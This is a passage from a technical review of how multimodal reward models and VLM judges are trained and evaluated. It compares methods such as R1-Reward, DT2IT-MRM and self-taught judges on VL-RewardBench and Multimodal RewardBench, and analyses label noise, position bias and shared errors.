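The weights in the last three formulas matter less once every output has the right format. The format term is then the same for the whole group, so GRPO subtracts it and only the verdict affects training.

*R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) differs in also rewarding consistency between the judge's reasons and its verdict. The judge sometimes argued for one answer and then chose the other, and a reward for the verdict alone reinforces this whenever the choice happens to be right. A second VLM therefore checked whether the reasons supported the verdict. The judge received the extra half-point only if they did and the verdict was right, so that consistent mistakes would earn nothing. This check would not catch the early judge in the bus example, whose reasons supported its verdict but overlooked the colour.

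R1-Reward began with supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 pairs, roughly half of them labelled by people, with reasons written by GPT-4o. For reinforcement learning, the researchers kept only pairs on which GPT-4o had needed at least two attempts to match the label or had failed three times. This filter selects difficult pairs but also pairs with wrong labels, as the filter behind VL-RewardBench does. The two stages together took about 20 hours on four H800 graphics processors.

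*Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on what each stage of training adds. Its model, UnifiedReward-Think, was built from an existing judge, UnifiedReward, that scored 67.5% on VL-RewardBench. Training on 5,000 examples of GPT-4o's reasoning taught the judge the format, but its score fell slightly to 66.9%. The judge then assessed a larger set of pairs, and training on its own correct judgments raised the score to 72.1%. GRPO on the pairs it had misjudged raised it to 73.8%. Most of the gain came from the judge's own correct judgments, although labels were still necessary to identify them. Applying GRPO directly to UnifiedReward, without written reasons, reached only 69.0%, but that version also skipped the earlier stages, so the reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

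In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name on about 40,000 pairs from LLaVA-Critic's data, deleting GPT's explanations and criteria so that the model would not simply copy them. Its score on VL-RewardBench rose from 50.7% to 61.5%. The training also made the model better at answering questions itself, and its average on nine tests of image reasoning rose from 42.1% to 45.8%. But of four models that other developers had trained from the same VLM to solve visual problems, three judged worse than the original, and one of those, Vision-R1, scored only 29.3%.

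Reinforcement learning helps most clearly when the task changes. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained one judge by reinforcement learning (MT-RL-Judge) and another by fine-tuning. Both learned from six datasets of yes-or-no questions about single images, most of them about generated images, and they usually scored within two points of each other on these tasks. The researchers then asked both to choose the safer of two images, a format neither had seen in training. MT-RL-Judge scored 82.2 on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. The fine-tuned judge scored 49.4, far below the untrained model's 73.1. Reasoning may explain part of the gap, because MT-RL-Judge wrote reasons before its verdict while the fine-tuned judge learned only labels.

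### R1-Reward under a second test

Zhang, Lu and colleagues reported that R1-Reward scored 71.9% on VL-RewardBench and 82.2% on Multimodal RewardBench, where it was the highest score at the time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reran the released model and measured 50.8% and 53.0%. They found that the original evaluation had always shown the answer labeled as better first, so any tendency to pick the first answer raised the score. They also found that the judge often repeated itself endlessly without giving a verdict.

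The second test may underestimate the judge if a better way of reading its output would recover more verdicts. But the original scores still cannot be used as evidence of accuracy. They also affect later papers, including *BaseReward*, which lists R1-Reward's original scores beside its own.

### DT2IT-MRM: removing bias from the pairs

DT2IT-MRM, from April 2026, is a scalar model built on Qwen3-VL-8B, and its developers put most of their effort into the data. They identified three faults in existing sets. Chosen and rejected answers often come from different models, so style gives the label away. Most pairs have a large difference in quality, so the model sees few close calls. And teachers often label pairs without knowing the correct answer. To avoid these faults, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built new pairs in five steps:

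1. They collected questions about images from existing training sets, each with a reference answer.
2. For each question, they picked one of six VLMs at random and sampled several answers from it. Answers from the same model tend to have the same style.
3. GPT-5.2 scored all the answers to a question together, with the reference answer available. It gave each answer 0 to 10 on six criteria (accuracy, helpfulness, completeness, language, creativity and ethics) and weighted the criteria to suit the question.
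4. If all the answers scored low, a randomly chosen commercial model wrote a better one with the help of the reference answer. If all scored high, the original VLM answered again from a noisy copy of the image, which produced worse answers.
5. GPT-5.2 scored each answer again by itself, so that the order of the answers could have no effect. A pair stayed in the set only if both rounds of scoring favoured the same answer.

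This produced 337,000 pairs. The fourth step reintroduces some differences in style, because the better answer can come from another model, but rotating the commercial models makes any one style a less reliable clue to which answer is better.

The researchers added 133,000 pairs made from human preferences between generated images. The reward model receives both images and the prompt used to generate them, and learns to score a sentence such as "Image 1 is better than Image 2" above its opposite. *Omni-Reward* had treated the image as the input and its prompt as the answer. With 50,000 training pairs in either format, the model scored about 10 points higher on both benchmarks using the new one.

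### DT2IT-MRM: cleaning the public datasets

The second half of the method cleans five public datasets: RLAIF-V, POVID, VLFeedback, WildVision-Battle and MM-RLHF. Several reward models first estimate how strongly the chosen answer in each pair beats the rejected one. Of the pairs where the rejected answer scores higher, the researchers swap the labels of the half with the strongest disagreement. They then score every pair with their own reward model and keep those where the scores match the label. For the other pairs, several VLMs compare the answers in both orders, and the majority vote decides the label. The researchers drop pairs with a tied vote.

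The researchers trained a new reward model on the combined data, used it to check the whole set again, and trained once more. The first round covered three datasets and the second covered the other two. They removed pairs that overlapped with the benchmarks, leaving a final set of 929,000.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs, scored together only | 355,000 | 74.7% | 76.4% |
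| With better or worse answers added | 405,000 | 75.6% | 77.2% |
| With separate scoring as a check | 337,000 | 77.7% | 78.8% |
| With converted image preferences | 470,000 | 79.1% | 79.3% |
| With five public datasets, uncleaned | 942,000 | 77.9% | 74.2% |
| With three public datasets, cleaned | 869,000 | 82.1% | 79.4% |
| With all five, cleaned | 929,000 | 83.5% | 79.3% |

Adding the uncleaned datasets doubled the amount of data but lowered the score on Multimodal RewardBench by 5.1 points. Cleaning the data restored the score. The final set is only 13,000 pairs smaller than the uncleaned one, so most of the benefit probably came from correcting labels rather than discarding pairs.

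However, cleaning did not raise the score on Multimodal RewardBench above its earlier level. The cleaned data raised scores by 4.4 points on VL-RewardBench and by 4.7 points on a third benchmark, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, which has only 170 samples. But four of the five datasets also supplied pairs for VL-RewardBench, and the fifth, MM-RLHF, closely resembles MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Even if no pairs overlap, the new data may resemble these two benchmarks more than ordinary requests do.

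The number of pairs had surprisingly little effect. With only 50,000 of the new pairs, the model scored 75.9% on VL-RewardBench and 78.0% on Multimodal RewardBench. The same number of pairs from MM-RLHF, which people ranked by hand, gave 51.2% and 75.7%. The chosen answers in MM-RLHF often come from stronger models, so a reward model can learn those models' style even if every label is right. The difference in scores therefore doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 labels better than people do.

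### Choosing what to judge

A single score doesn't reveal whether an answer lost because of a miscounted object or a biased remark. VL-MDR, the scalar model by Chen, Huang and colleagues, divides the score among 21 dimensions, such as object location, counting, geometry and privacy. From the image and the request alone, it selects the three most relevant dimensions. It then scores the answer on each of them and combines the results:

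$$R = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\, \sigma(s_k)$$

where *s*ₖ is the score on dimension *k*, and the weights *α*ₖ add up to 1 and are zero for the 18 dimensions not selected. A developer can see which dimensions counted and how the answer did on each, though not which detail was wrong.

Three large open VLMs labelled the dimensions for 414,000 public pairs. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models agreed on its dimensions and their overall verdict matched the original label, which left 321,000.

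In a controlled test with 200,000 pairs, accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 64.6% with an ordinary single score and 70.8% with the full method. Most of this gain came from scoring 21 dimensions with separate labels, which alone raised accuracy to 69.8%. Selecting three dimensions added only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance on a benchmark of this size.

### The best trained models as of April 2026

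The table gives overall accuracy for models trained on labels from people or stronger models, with repeat tests where they exist. It also includes GPT-5.2, which had no special training as a judge, for comparison.

| Model | Size | Source of labels | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT2IT-MRM (April 2026) | 8B | GPT-5.2 with reference answers, people, cleaned public sets | 83.5% | 79.3% |
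| BaseReward (September 2025) | 7B | People and AI models, public sets | 82.2% | 72.8% |
| UnifiedReward-Think (May 2025) | 7B | People and GPT-4o | 73.8% (repeats: 73.0%, 71.5%) | 62.1%, 66.7% (outside tests) |
| Skywork-VL Reward (May 2025) | 7B | GPT-4o, open models and people | 73.1% | 74.4%, 65.7% (outside tests) |
| VL-MDR (2026) | 7B | People and AI models, checked by three VLMs | 73.1% | 69.0% |
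| IXC-2.5-Reward (January 2025) | 7B | GPT-4o and answer checks | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 (August 2025) | 7B | People and GPT models | 61.5% | – |
| R1-Reward (May 2025) | 7B | People and AI models | 71.9% (repeat: 50.8%) | 82.2% (repeat: 53.0%) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | – | No judge training | 70.2% | 75.3% |

DT2IT-MRM has the strongest results overall, but its 1.3-point lead over BaseReward on VL-RewardBench could be due to chance. BaseReward's 82.2% is also uncertain. Its scores on the three groups imply an overall accuracy of about 86%, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues could not repeat the test because the model is not public. On Multimodal RewardBench, the 85.6% that Qiu and colleagues report for their 7-billion-parameter judge is higher than any score in the table, but it is hard to compare with those scores for the reasons described earlier.

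The same model's score can differ between studies by more than the gap between models. Skywork-VL Reward scored 74.4% on Multimodal RewardBench in one paper and 65.7% in another. The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the starting point for many of these models, scored 31.9%, 48.0% and 50.7% on VL-RewardBench in three papers. GPT-5.2's 70.2% is well below the 81.7% that Laskar and colleagues measured for the older GPT-5, so the advantage of trained models over general-purpose ones may be much smaller than it appears in the table.

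### What labels cost and what a judge inherits

Human labels remain the most expensive part. Skywork-VL Reward used about 50,000 human comparisons of answers to reasoning problems. At the rates used earlier, reading each one once would take about 900 hours and cost about $225,000. Difficult physics and chemistry questions would probably take longer.

Teacher labels are far cheaper. Lin and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 labels cost 5 to 10 cents per prompt. DT2IT-MRM's new pairs probably cost more each, since GPT-5.2 scores every answer twice and writes its own reference answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues considered relabeling all the public data with a commercial model too expensive, so their method sends only disputed pairs to other VLMs.

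A judge trained on a teacher's labels also learns the teacher's mistakes. If GPT-4o misreads a chart and prefers the wrong answer, the pair enters the training set with the wrong label, and the loss penalizes judges most when they read the chart correctly. The teacher's preference for the first answer or a particular style can also affect the labels. LLaVA-Critic-R1 deletes the teacher's reasons, which removes the teacher's stated criteria but leaves any bias in its verdicts.

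Filtering by agreement among several models removes errors that only one of them makes, but it can also remove the pairs that would correct a mistake they share. VL-MDR's filter discards any pair on which its three judges contradict the original label, even if the label is right. Shared mistakes are also a weakness of DT2IT-MRM, in which several reward models first vote on each public pair. If they make the same mistake as DT2IT-MRM's own reward model, the wrong label stays and no VLM reviews it.

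A judge trained on a stronger model's labels can still do better than that model. DT2IT-MRM scored 79.5% on the general correctness pairs of Multimodal RewardBench, while GPT-5.2 scored 60.7% when it judged them directly. This is probably because GPT-5.2 had reference answers when it labelled the training data but not during the test. The advantage depends on having a reference answer, which is easy to get for a chart question but harder for an open-ended description of a photograph.

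## How a judge makes and filters its own training data

In the method Lin and colleagues published in December 2025, a single open VLM, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, writes the answers, makes some of them worse and judges the results. The method doesn't require reference answers or a teacher model.

### The steps of the method

1. Lin and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from LLaVA-OneVision, a public training collection that covers captions, reasoning, mathematics and code. They used only prompts with a single image, and at most 10,000 from any one dataset in the collection.
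2. They divided the prompts into open questions, which call for a caption or a long answer, and closed questions, which have a letter, a number or a short phrase as the answer.
3. For an open question, the model writes an answer and a version with changed details (detail alteration). For a closed question, the model answers 16 times, and a program pairs the most frequent answer with a different one (majority voting).
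4. The current judge compares the answers in each pair in both orders, writing its reasons before each verdict. In the first round, this judge is the original model.
5. A pair stays in the training set only if the judge picks the intended answer in both orders.
6. Supervised fine-tuning on the judge's own reasons and verdicts from those pairs produces the next judge, which then assesses new pairs.

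The training data contains no human preference labels or ground-truth answers. But human labels influenced when training stopped, because Lin and colleagues ended it when scores on either benchmark rose by less than 1% over three rounds, and both benchmarks have human-checked labels. Using a held-out set of the model's own pairs to decide when to stop would have kept the benchmarks as independent tests.

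### Self-Taught Evaluators, the text-only forerunner

The cycle of judging, filtering and retraining comes from earlier work on text. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a language model answer a request, then write a similar but different request and a good answer to it. This second answer served as the worse answer to the original request. It was fluent, so the judge had to notice that it did not fit the request. On RewardBench, a benchmark for judges of text, this approach scored 83.8%, compared with 80.7% when the model was simply asked to write a bad answer.

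The judge assessed each pair 15 times. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues kept one correct judgment per pair, chosen at random, and dropped pairs that had none. Five rounds of training raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's RewardBench score from 75.4% to 88.3%. The same model reached 87.0% after four rounds of training on HelpSteer2, a set of human-labelled pairs.

Another model, Mixtral, wrote the answers and the first round of judgments, so this judge's training data was not entirely its own. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues restarted from the original Llama model in every round, whereas Lin and colleagues continued from the previous judge. With Lin and colleagues' method, a flaw learned in one round carries over into the next.

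The text method presented the two answers in random order but did not require the judge to be right in both orders. On pairs from HelpSteer2, average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 71.0% over five rounds, while the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose only from 56.5% to 60.6%. The verdict therefore changed with the order in about 18% of pairs before training and 21% afterwards. Random order alone evidently did not remove position bias, which is a good reason for the stricter filter that Lin and colleagues use.

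Wang, Kulikov and colleagues warn that the starting model must already be reasonably aligned with human preferences. The approach needs no new preference labels, but it still depends on the human feedback used to train the original model.

### Detail alteration for open questions

For each open question about an image, the model writes two separate answers. It keeps one unchanged as the chosen answer and replaces one or two details in the other to make it contradict the picture, keeping the length, structure, tone and style the same. A preference for longer or livelier answers should not help a judge pick the better answer in such a pair.

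Lin and colleagues wrote six versions of the rewriting instruction. Some vary the number of changes, and others place them near the beginning, middle or end, so a judge can't succeed by checking only the first sentence. For captions, the prompts also vary the length and include sample descriptions in the styles of ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen, Llama and Gemini, so that the captions don't all have the original model's default style.

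The paper's example is less subtle than the instruction calls for. The original answer describes a busy downtown area with glass skyscrapers of 40 to 50 storeys in afternoon sunlight. The altered one describes a quiet suburb with brick colonial buildings of 10 to 15 storeys in evening moonlight. It makes far more than two changes, and ten-storey colonial buildings sound odd even to a reader who hasn't seen the picture. If many pairs are like this one, a judge can pick the correct answer without using the image.

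The method assumes that the unaltered answer is better than the altered one. This can be wrong because the model alters a separate answer, and the unaltered one may already contain mistakes of its own. Suppose the first answer has three invented details and the second has none. After the model makes two changes to the second answer, it still has fewer errors than the first, but the method labels it as worse. If the model instead altered a copy of the first answer, both versions would share the original mistakes and the altered one would usually be worse.

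The wording of the instruction adds another risk. The instruction is to provide "alternative details" or change the perspective, with no requirement that the new detail contradict the image. The model could change "tall buildings" to "towering buildings", which introduces no error, or happen to replace a wrong detail with a right one.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) avoid most of these problems in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. They take the preferred answer from an existing dataset, alter visual details in it such as colours or counts, and check the result against a reference answer. They discard edits that did not produce the intended error. This check makes the labels more reliable, but it needs reference answers, which Lin and colleagues set out to do without.

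Even with this check, altered answers were not clearly better training data than ordinary preference pairs. Park and colleagues trained the same judge on 10,000 examples of each kind. Its pairwise accuracy, excluding ties, rose from 62.3% to 64.4% with altered answers and to 64.1% with ordinary pairs. The main advantage of altered answers is therefore that a model can produce them cheaply.

### Majority voting for closed questions

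Changing a detail works poorly for closed questions. If the whole answer is one letter, replacing A with D often gives a pair that is too easy, and a changed detail in a long solution doesn't resemble a real error in reasoning. Lin and colleagues therefore use mistakes the model makes on its own. The model answers each question 16 times with some randomness, and its most frequent answer becomes the chosen one. The rejected answer is picked at random from the answers that differ from the chosen one.

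A question is used only if at least five of the 16 answers are identical. Lin and colleagues also tried a threshold of three, which gave similar final accuracy but needed more training data. A threshold of eight left too few questions.

Five out of 16 is only 31%, so the "majority" can be a minority of the answers. The threshold also excludes almost nothing when there are few possible answers. With two or three options, some option must receive at least six of the 16 votes. With four options, the only split that fails is exactly four votes each. A model that guessed at random would produce that split with probability

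$$\frac{16!}{(4!)^4 \cdot 4^{16}} \approx 1.5\%$$

so about 98.5% of its pure guesses would pass. The threshold does more for numerical questions, where wrong answers can scatter over many values.

When the most frequent answer is wrong, the pair can mislead the judge. Suppose seven answers are B, five are C and four are D, and the right answer is C. The method labels B as better. If it draws C as the alternative, the label is backwards. If it draws D, both answers are wrong, so the label is meaningless.

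*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply on harder benchmarks. Training on these wrong answers makes the model give them more often, which increases their majority in the next round.

In *Unsupervised Post-Training for Multi-Modal LLM Reasoning via GRPO*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a VLM that answered questions rather than judging answers, with either majority answers or true answers as the target. They measured its average accuracy on four visual mathematics tests, which was 49.5% before training.

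| Training questions | With true answers | With majority answers |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry3K | 53.2% | 51.2% |
| GeoQA | 51.7% | 52.0% |
| MMR1 | 53.2% | 53.2% |
| ThinkLite-11K (questions the model rarely gets right) | – | 44.1% |

Majority answers worked about as well as true answers on two of the three ordinary datasets. On the hard questions, they left the model more than five points worse than before training. *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) also found that a small VLM lost accuracy when it trained repeatedly on its own consensus answers. Neither experiment used a judge to check the labels, so Lin and colleagues' method should do better if its filter removes wrong majority answers.

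### The two-order filter

The filter removes judgments that depend on the order of the answers. It also removes some wrong labels, because a judge that looks at the image should sometimes reject an answer that the method has wrongly labelled as better.

Only 19% of the data passed in the first round, compared with 43% in the fourth. A judge that guessed at random, separately for each order, would pass 25% of pairs (0.5 × 0.5). The original model probably fell below that because of strong position bias, although verdicts in an unreadable format could also have contributed.

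The filter discards the pairs that the judge gets wrong, which might have been the most useful for training. UnifiedReward-Think improved through reinforcement learning on such pairs, but its labels came from people and GPT-4o. When a judge disagrees with a label from its own model, there is no way to know which is wrong. Dropping the pair is safer, but the judge then learns mainly to repeat judgments it can already make.

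### What happens when the judge shares the generator's mistakes

How many wrong labels the filter removes depends on whether the judge's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. Let *e* be the share of wrong labels before filtering. Let *p* be the probability that the judge supports a label that is right, and *q* the probability that it supports one that is wrong. If its verdicts in the two orders are independent, the share of wrong labels after filtering is

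$$e' = \frac{e\,q^2}{e\,q^2 + (1-e)\,p^2}$$

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements from the paper. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pairs have wrong labels, and in each order the judge supports a right label 70% of the time and a wrong one 30% of the time. In the second row of the table, the judge tends to repeat the generator's mistake on half of the wrongly labelled pairs, supporting the wrong label 80% of the time. In the third row, it does so on all of them.

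| Judge | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Wrong share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the labels | 392 | 18 | about 4% |
| Shares half of the generator's mistakes | 392 | 73 | about 16% |
| Shares all of the generator's mistakes | 392 | 128 | about 25% |

The filter cuts the share of wrong labels from 20% to about 4% if errors are independent, but raises it to about 25% if they are shared. It helps only if *q* is smaller than *p*.

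With a single order, the shares would be about 10% for the independent judge and 22% for the one that shares every mistake. Checking both orders lowers the independent judge's share and raises the other's.

The 4% is probably too low even for a judge with independent errors. A judge that misreads an image in one order is likely to misread it in the other, so the second verdict adds less information than the formula assumes. The judge also writes several judgments for each pair, which affects the error rate. If one right judgment in each order were enough to keep a pair, five attempts per order would leave about 15% wrong labels. But nearly every pair would then pass, and the actual pass rate of 19% suggests that the filter was much stricter.

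An accuracy of 70% is realistic for a small VLM. Park and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B preferred the correct answer to a version with altered visual details in 69.5% of pairs. They also asked the model directly about the altered detail. In 14.0% of all pairs, it misjudged the answers and got the direct question wrong. In another 16.4%, it misjudged the answers despite getting the direct question right.

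The first group is more worrying for self-training. A model that misreads a sign when asked about it may well repeat the mistake in a caption and then approve that caption as a judge. The second group is more promising, because the model has the right information and could be trained to use it.

Related work on text also suggests that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models weaker than themselves because they accept wrong answers that they would have given too. The effect was sometimes especially large for models from the same company as the judge. In the first round of Lin and colleagues' method, the judge and the generator are the same model, and later judges are derived from it. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that agreement checks miss consistent shared errors because these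 produce no contradiction. Judging a pair of responses in both orders is one such check, so it can detect verdicts that change with the order but not mistakes that the judge makes in both orders.

The pass rate doesn't reveal the problem either. In the illustration, the judge with independent errors passes 410 of the 1,000 pairs, and the judge that shares every mistake passes 520. The rise from 19% to 43% over four rounds could therefore reflect better judging, closer agreement with the generator's mistakes, or both. Checking a few hundred of the surviving pairs by hand would help tell these explanations apart.

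Shared errors also do more damage than the same number of random errors. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared the direction of training under correct and corrupted rewards in reinforcement learning on text-only mathematics. A value of 1 means that both move the model in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the value at about 1, but reversing the same share according to answer length lowered it to 0.29.

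Random errors push the model in different directions and largely cancel out across many questions, while systematic errors add up. Lin and colleagues use fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so these values don't transfer directly, but the same reasoning applies. A few random wrong labels should do little harm, but a filter that repeatedly approves the more detailed answer would teach the judge to prefer detail.

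### The loss and the computing cost

For reasons *R* and a verdict *D*, the loss in supervised fine-tuning is

$$L = -\sum \log P(R, D \mid I, Q, y^c, y^r)$$

where the sum runs over all the judgments kept. Each term splits into two parts:

$$\log P(R, D \mid x) = \log P(R \mid x) + \log P(D \mid R, x)$$

Here *x* stands for the whole input. The first part trains the judge to write these reasons, and the second trains it to reach this verdict after them. The reasons may be a hundred words long while the verdict is a single letter, so most of the training signal usually comes from the reasons. Unlike GRPO, this loss has no term that makes bad judgments less probable, and the discarded judgments have no effect.

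Each round of fine-tuning goes through the data five times on eight GPUs. The roughly 400 H100 hours mentioned earlier cover both generating the data and training the model, which would take about 50 hours on eight GPUs. At an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, the total would be about $1,200. Training R1-Reward took only about 80 GPU-hours, but that figure doesn't include obtaining the labels.

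### Majority answers compared with true answers

LLaVA-OneVision includes true answers to its closed questions, so Lin and colleagues could test how much the method loses by ignoring them. In the alternative version, the chosen answer matches the true answer and the rejected answer doesn't. The filter and the training stay the same.

Majority voting did better, by an average of 8.6% on the reasoning pairs of VL-RewardBench and 9.5% on the visual question answering pairs of Multimodal RewardBench. Part of the reason was that more pairs passed the filter in each round when majority answers supplied the labels. When Lin and colleagues cut the majority set to the size of the other set, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

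The illustration suggests why more pairs pass with majority labels. Suppose again that the judge shares the generator's mistakes on all 200 questions where the majority is wrong. It passes 128 of those pairs with majority labels, but only 8 (0.2 × 0.2 × 200) with true labels, because it then has to choose the true answer over the wrong one it usually prefers. The majority set has 520 pairs and the true-answer set has 400, but the extra pairs have wrong labels. A larger set therefore doesn't necessarily show that majority voting "filters more efficiently", as Lin and colleagues put it.

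Another cause is harmless. When all 16 answers to a question are wrong, the true-answer version has no chosen answer, so it drops the question before the judge sees it.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. Lin and colleagues usually report gains relative to the starting score, so an 8.6% gain on a score in the fifties would be about five percentage points. The reasoning group has only 318 pairs, so chance could produce a difference that large. The visual question answering result is stronger, because it would be about six points on 1,200 pairs.

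In other experiments, training on true answers has worked about as well as training on majority answers, or better. Wei and colleagues found the two about equal on GeoQA and MMR1, and true answers ahead on Geometry3K. Wilson and colleagues trained a text model with each kind of label and took the most frequent of 64 answers to each question in a mathematics test. Accuracy rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with true ones. Lin and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a judge can learn from majority labels, but weak evidence that true answers are worse.

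### Right verdicts with bad reasons

The advantage remained when both sets were the same size. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because the judge may reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In their example, an image shows a long string of digits. One answer copies the string with an extra zero, while the other copies it correctly and adds that the text is purple, pixelated and centred. The judge picks the correct answer, but its reasoning cites the description of the font, colour and layout and omits the difference in the digits.

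This judgment would pass the filter if the judge gave the same verdict with the two answers swapped. That is likely, because the correct answer is the more detailed one in either position. Training on the judgment would then make the judge more likely to reason this way, even though the more detailed answer in the next pair might be wrong, as it was for the photograph of the cat on the laptop.

The example shows a real weakness but doesn't explain why majority voting would do better. Lin and colleagues suggest that a judge needs sounder reasoning to succeed on many pairs with different kinds of errors. However, their filter checks one pair at a time, and it accepts bad reasons just as readily when the label comes from a majority vote. They acknowledge that they can't show majority voting removes such cases.

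Text-only judges often reach right verdicts for bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini-3-Pro to compare judges' reasons with reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, 45.8% of Qwen3-8B's right verdicts had reasons that missed the point of the reference. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the share was 40.0%, and it rose to 46.9% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only right verdicts. When the reward also required matching reasons, the share was 29.2%. These shares may be too high, because reasons can differ from a reference and still be valid.

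In *Judging the Justification*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) train a judge to give better reasons without using reference explanations. They sample eight judgments of each pair of responses and score the reasons on whether the claims are true, whether they cover the important differences, and whether they support the verdict. If all eight verdicts are right, the judge learns to prefer the best-reasoned judgment to the worst. With Qwen3-8B, this raised accuracy on the text benchmark RM-Bench to 76.2%, compared with 73.5% when training used only the verdicts.

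The same step could follow the two-order filter, which currently treats all correct verdicts alike. For images, this step would have to check the claims against the picture. If the same VLM did this, it could approve its own misreadings again. A separate tool for reading text or counting objects would be less likely to make the same mistakes, and in the transcription example it would only have to compare the digits.

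## What four rounds of self-training achieved

Lin and colleagues report that over four rounds of self-training, Llama-3.2-11B's macro average on VL-RewardBench rose from 38.3% to 53.8%, and its average on Multimodal RewardBench from 49.9% to 53.9%. The gain on VL-RewardBench is much larger, but most of it only brought the judge from far below chance to about chance. The best evidence that the judge learned to recognise better answers comes from the visual questions in Multimodal RewardBench.

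### VL-RewardBench: from below chance to about chance

The table compares the judge with the untrained model it started from and with three larger models. The untrained model has two sets of scores because Li and colleagues tested it along with the larger models. Figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from Lin and colleagues' other scores.

| Model | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
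|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, untrained (Lin and colleagues) | 30%* | 30.4% | 54.9% | 37%* | 38.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, untrained (Li and colleagues) | 33.3% | 38.4% | 56.6% | 42.9% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B after four rounds | 50.3% | 51.4% | 59.6% | 53.3%* | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.4% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 42.6% | 57.3% | 61.7% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
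| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% | 62.4% |

The judge gained about 21 points on both the general and the hallucination pairs, but both final scores were so close to 50% that guessing would explain them. The judge may have only lost its preference for the wrong answers, or learned to judge some of the pairs. Showing it each pair in both orders would help to tell which, because a judge that guesses would often change its verdict. The final reasoning score of 59.6% is clearly above chance, but it started at 54.9%, so the gain is about 15 of 318 pairs.

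Even after the rise, the score on general pairs is 50.3%, which is too low to show that the synthetic data captures the same signals as real users' requests and preferences. Lin and colleagues conclude from the rise that it does, because these pairs come partly from real users.

The abstract describes the judge as "often outperforming much larger models" and names the three larger models in the table. On VL-RewardBench, the judge outperforms them only on the general pairs, where it got 92 of 183 right and GPT-4o got 90. All three larger models did better on both hallucination and reasoning. The judge matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-90B in the macro average only because of its lead on the small general group. When every pair counts equally, it is two to three points behind them.

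The size of the gain depends on which starting score is right. The macro average rose by 11.0 points if measured from Li and colleagues' 42.8%, rather than 15.5. Most of the disagreement is in the hallucination group, where the two scores for the same untrained model differ by 8 points, or about 60 pairs. Li and colleagues' higher score might come from a difference in the prompt or in the treatment of unreadable verdicts, but not from their repeated voting, which tends to lower scores that are already below 50%. If Lin and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as wrong, some of the gain came from learning the output format.

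Their scores for the three larger models are identical to those Li and colleagues published, so they probably come from that paper. In that case, the trained judge and the larger models were not tested under the same conditions, and gaps of a few points between them mean little.

The abstract also gives the final "overall accuracy" as 0.51, as does the version that the machine-learning conference ICLR lists for 2026. This figure matches neither the macro average of 53.8% nor the overall accuracy of about 53.3%. It could be left over from an earlier run or be the hallucination score of 0.514. The 53.8% is more trustworthy because it is the mean of the three published group scores.

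### Multimodal RewardBench: a gain in one category

The untrained model's original scores on Multimodal RewardBench come from Yasunaga and colleagues. Where they split a category in two, the table gives the mean of the two scores.

| Category | Untrained (Yasunaga and colleagues) | Untrained (Lin and colleagues) | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 61.8% | 59.0% | 59.1% |
| Reasoning | 51.2% | 51.7% | 53.1% |
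| Safety | 35.7% | 31.7% | 32.9% |
| Visual question answering | 55.8% | 56.5% | 68.9% |
| Average | 52.4% | 49.9% | 53.9% |

The improvement in visual question answering is the strongest result in the paper. After training, the judge got about 149 more of the 1,200 pairs right, far more than chance would produce. Drifting towards random choice can't explain the gain, because the judge started above 50%. Lin and colleagues describe it as an 18% relative improvement, but their two scores imply 22%. The trained judge closed more than half the gap to Llama-3.2-90B, which scored 77.1%, though GPT-4o scored higher still, at 87.2%.

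Lin and colleagues attribute this gain to the training pairs made by majority voting. That is plausible, because those pairs closely resemble the test, with a short right answer beside a short wrong one. The resemblance also means the judge improved most where the test was closest to its training data.

Scores in the other categories barely changed. In two of them, general and safety, the trained judge scored lower than the untrained model had in the original test. Its average was 4.0 points above the starting score Lin and colleagues measured but only 1.5 above the one Yasunaga and colleagues reported, although the two papers may weight the categories differently. At 53.9%, the trained judge is about level with the untrained Molmo-7B (54.3%) and well behind Llama-3.2-90B (62.4%).

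### Progress from round to round

Lin and colleagues report an average improvement across both benchmarks of 10% in the first round and about 3% in each later round. These must be relative gains, since they compound to about 20%, close to the actual 22% rise in the mean of the two benchmark averages. The first round accounts for nearly half of the total gain in points.

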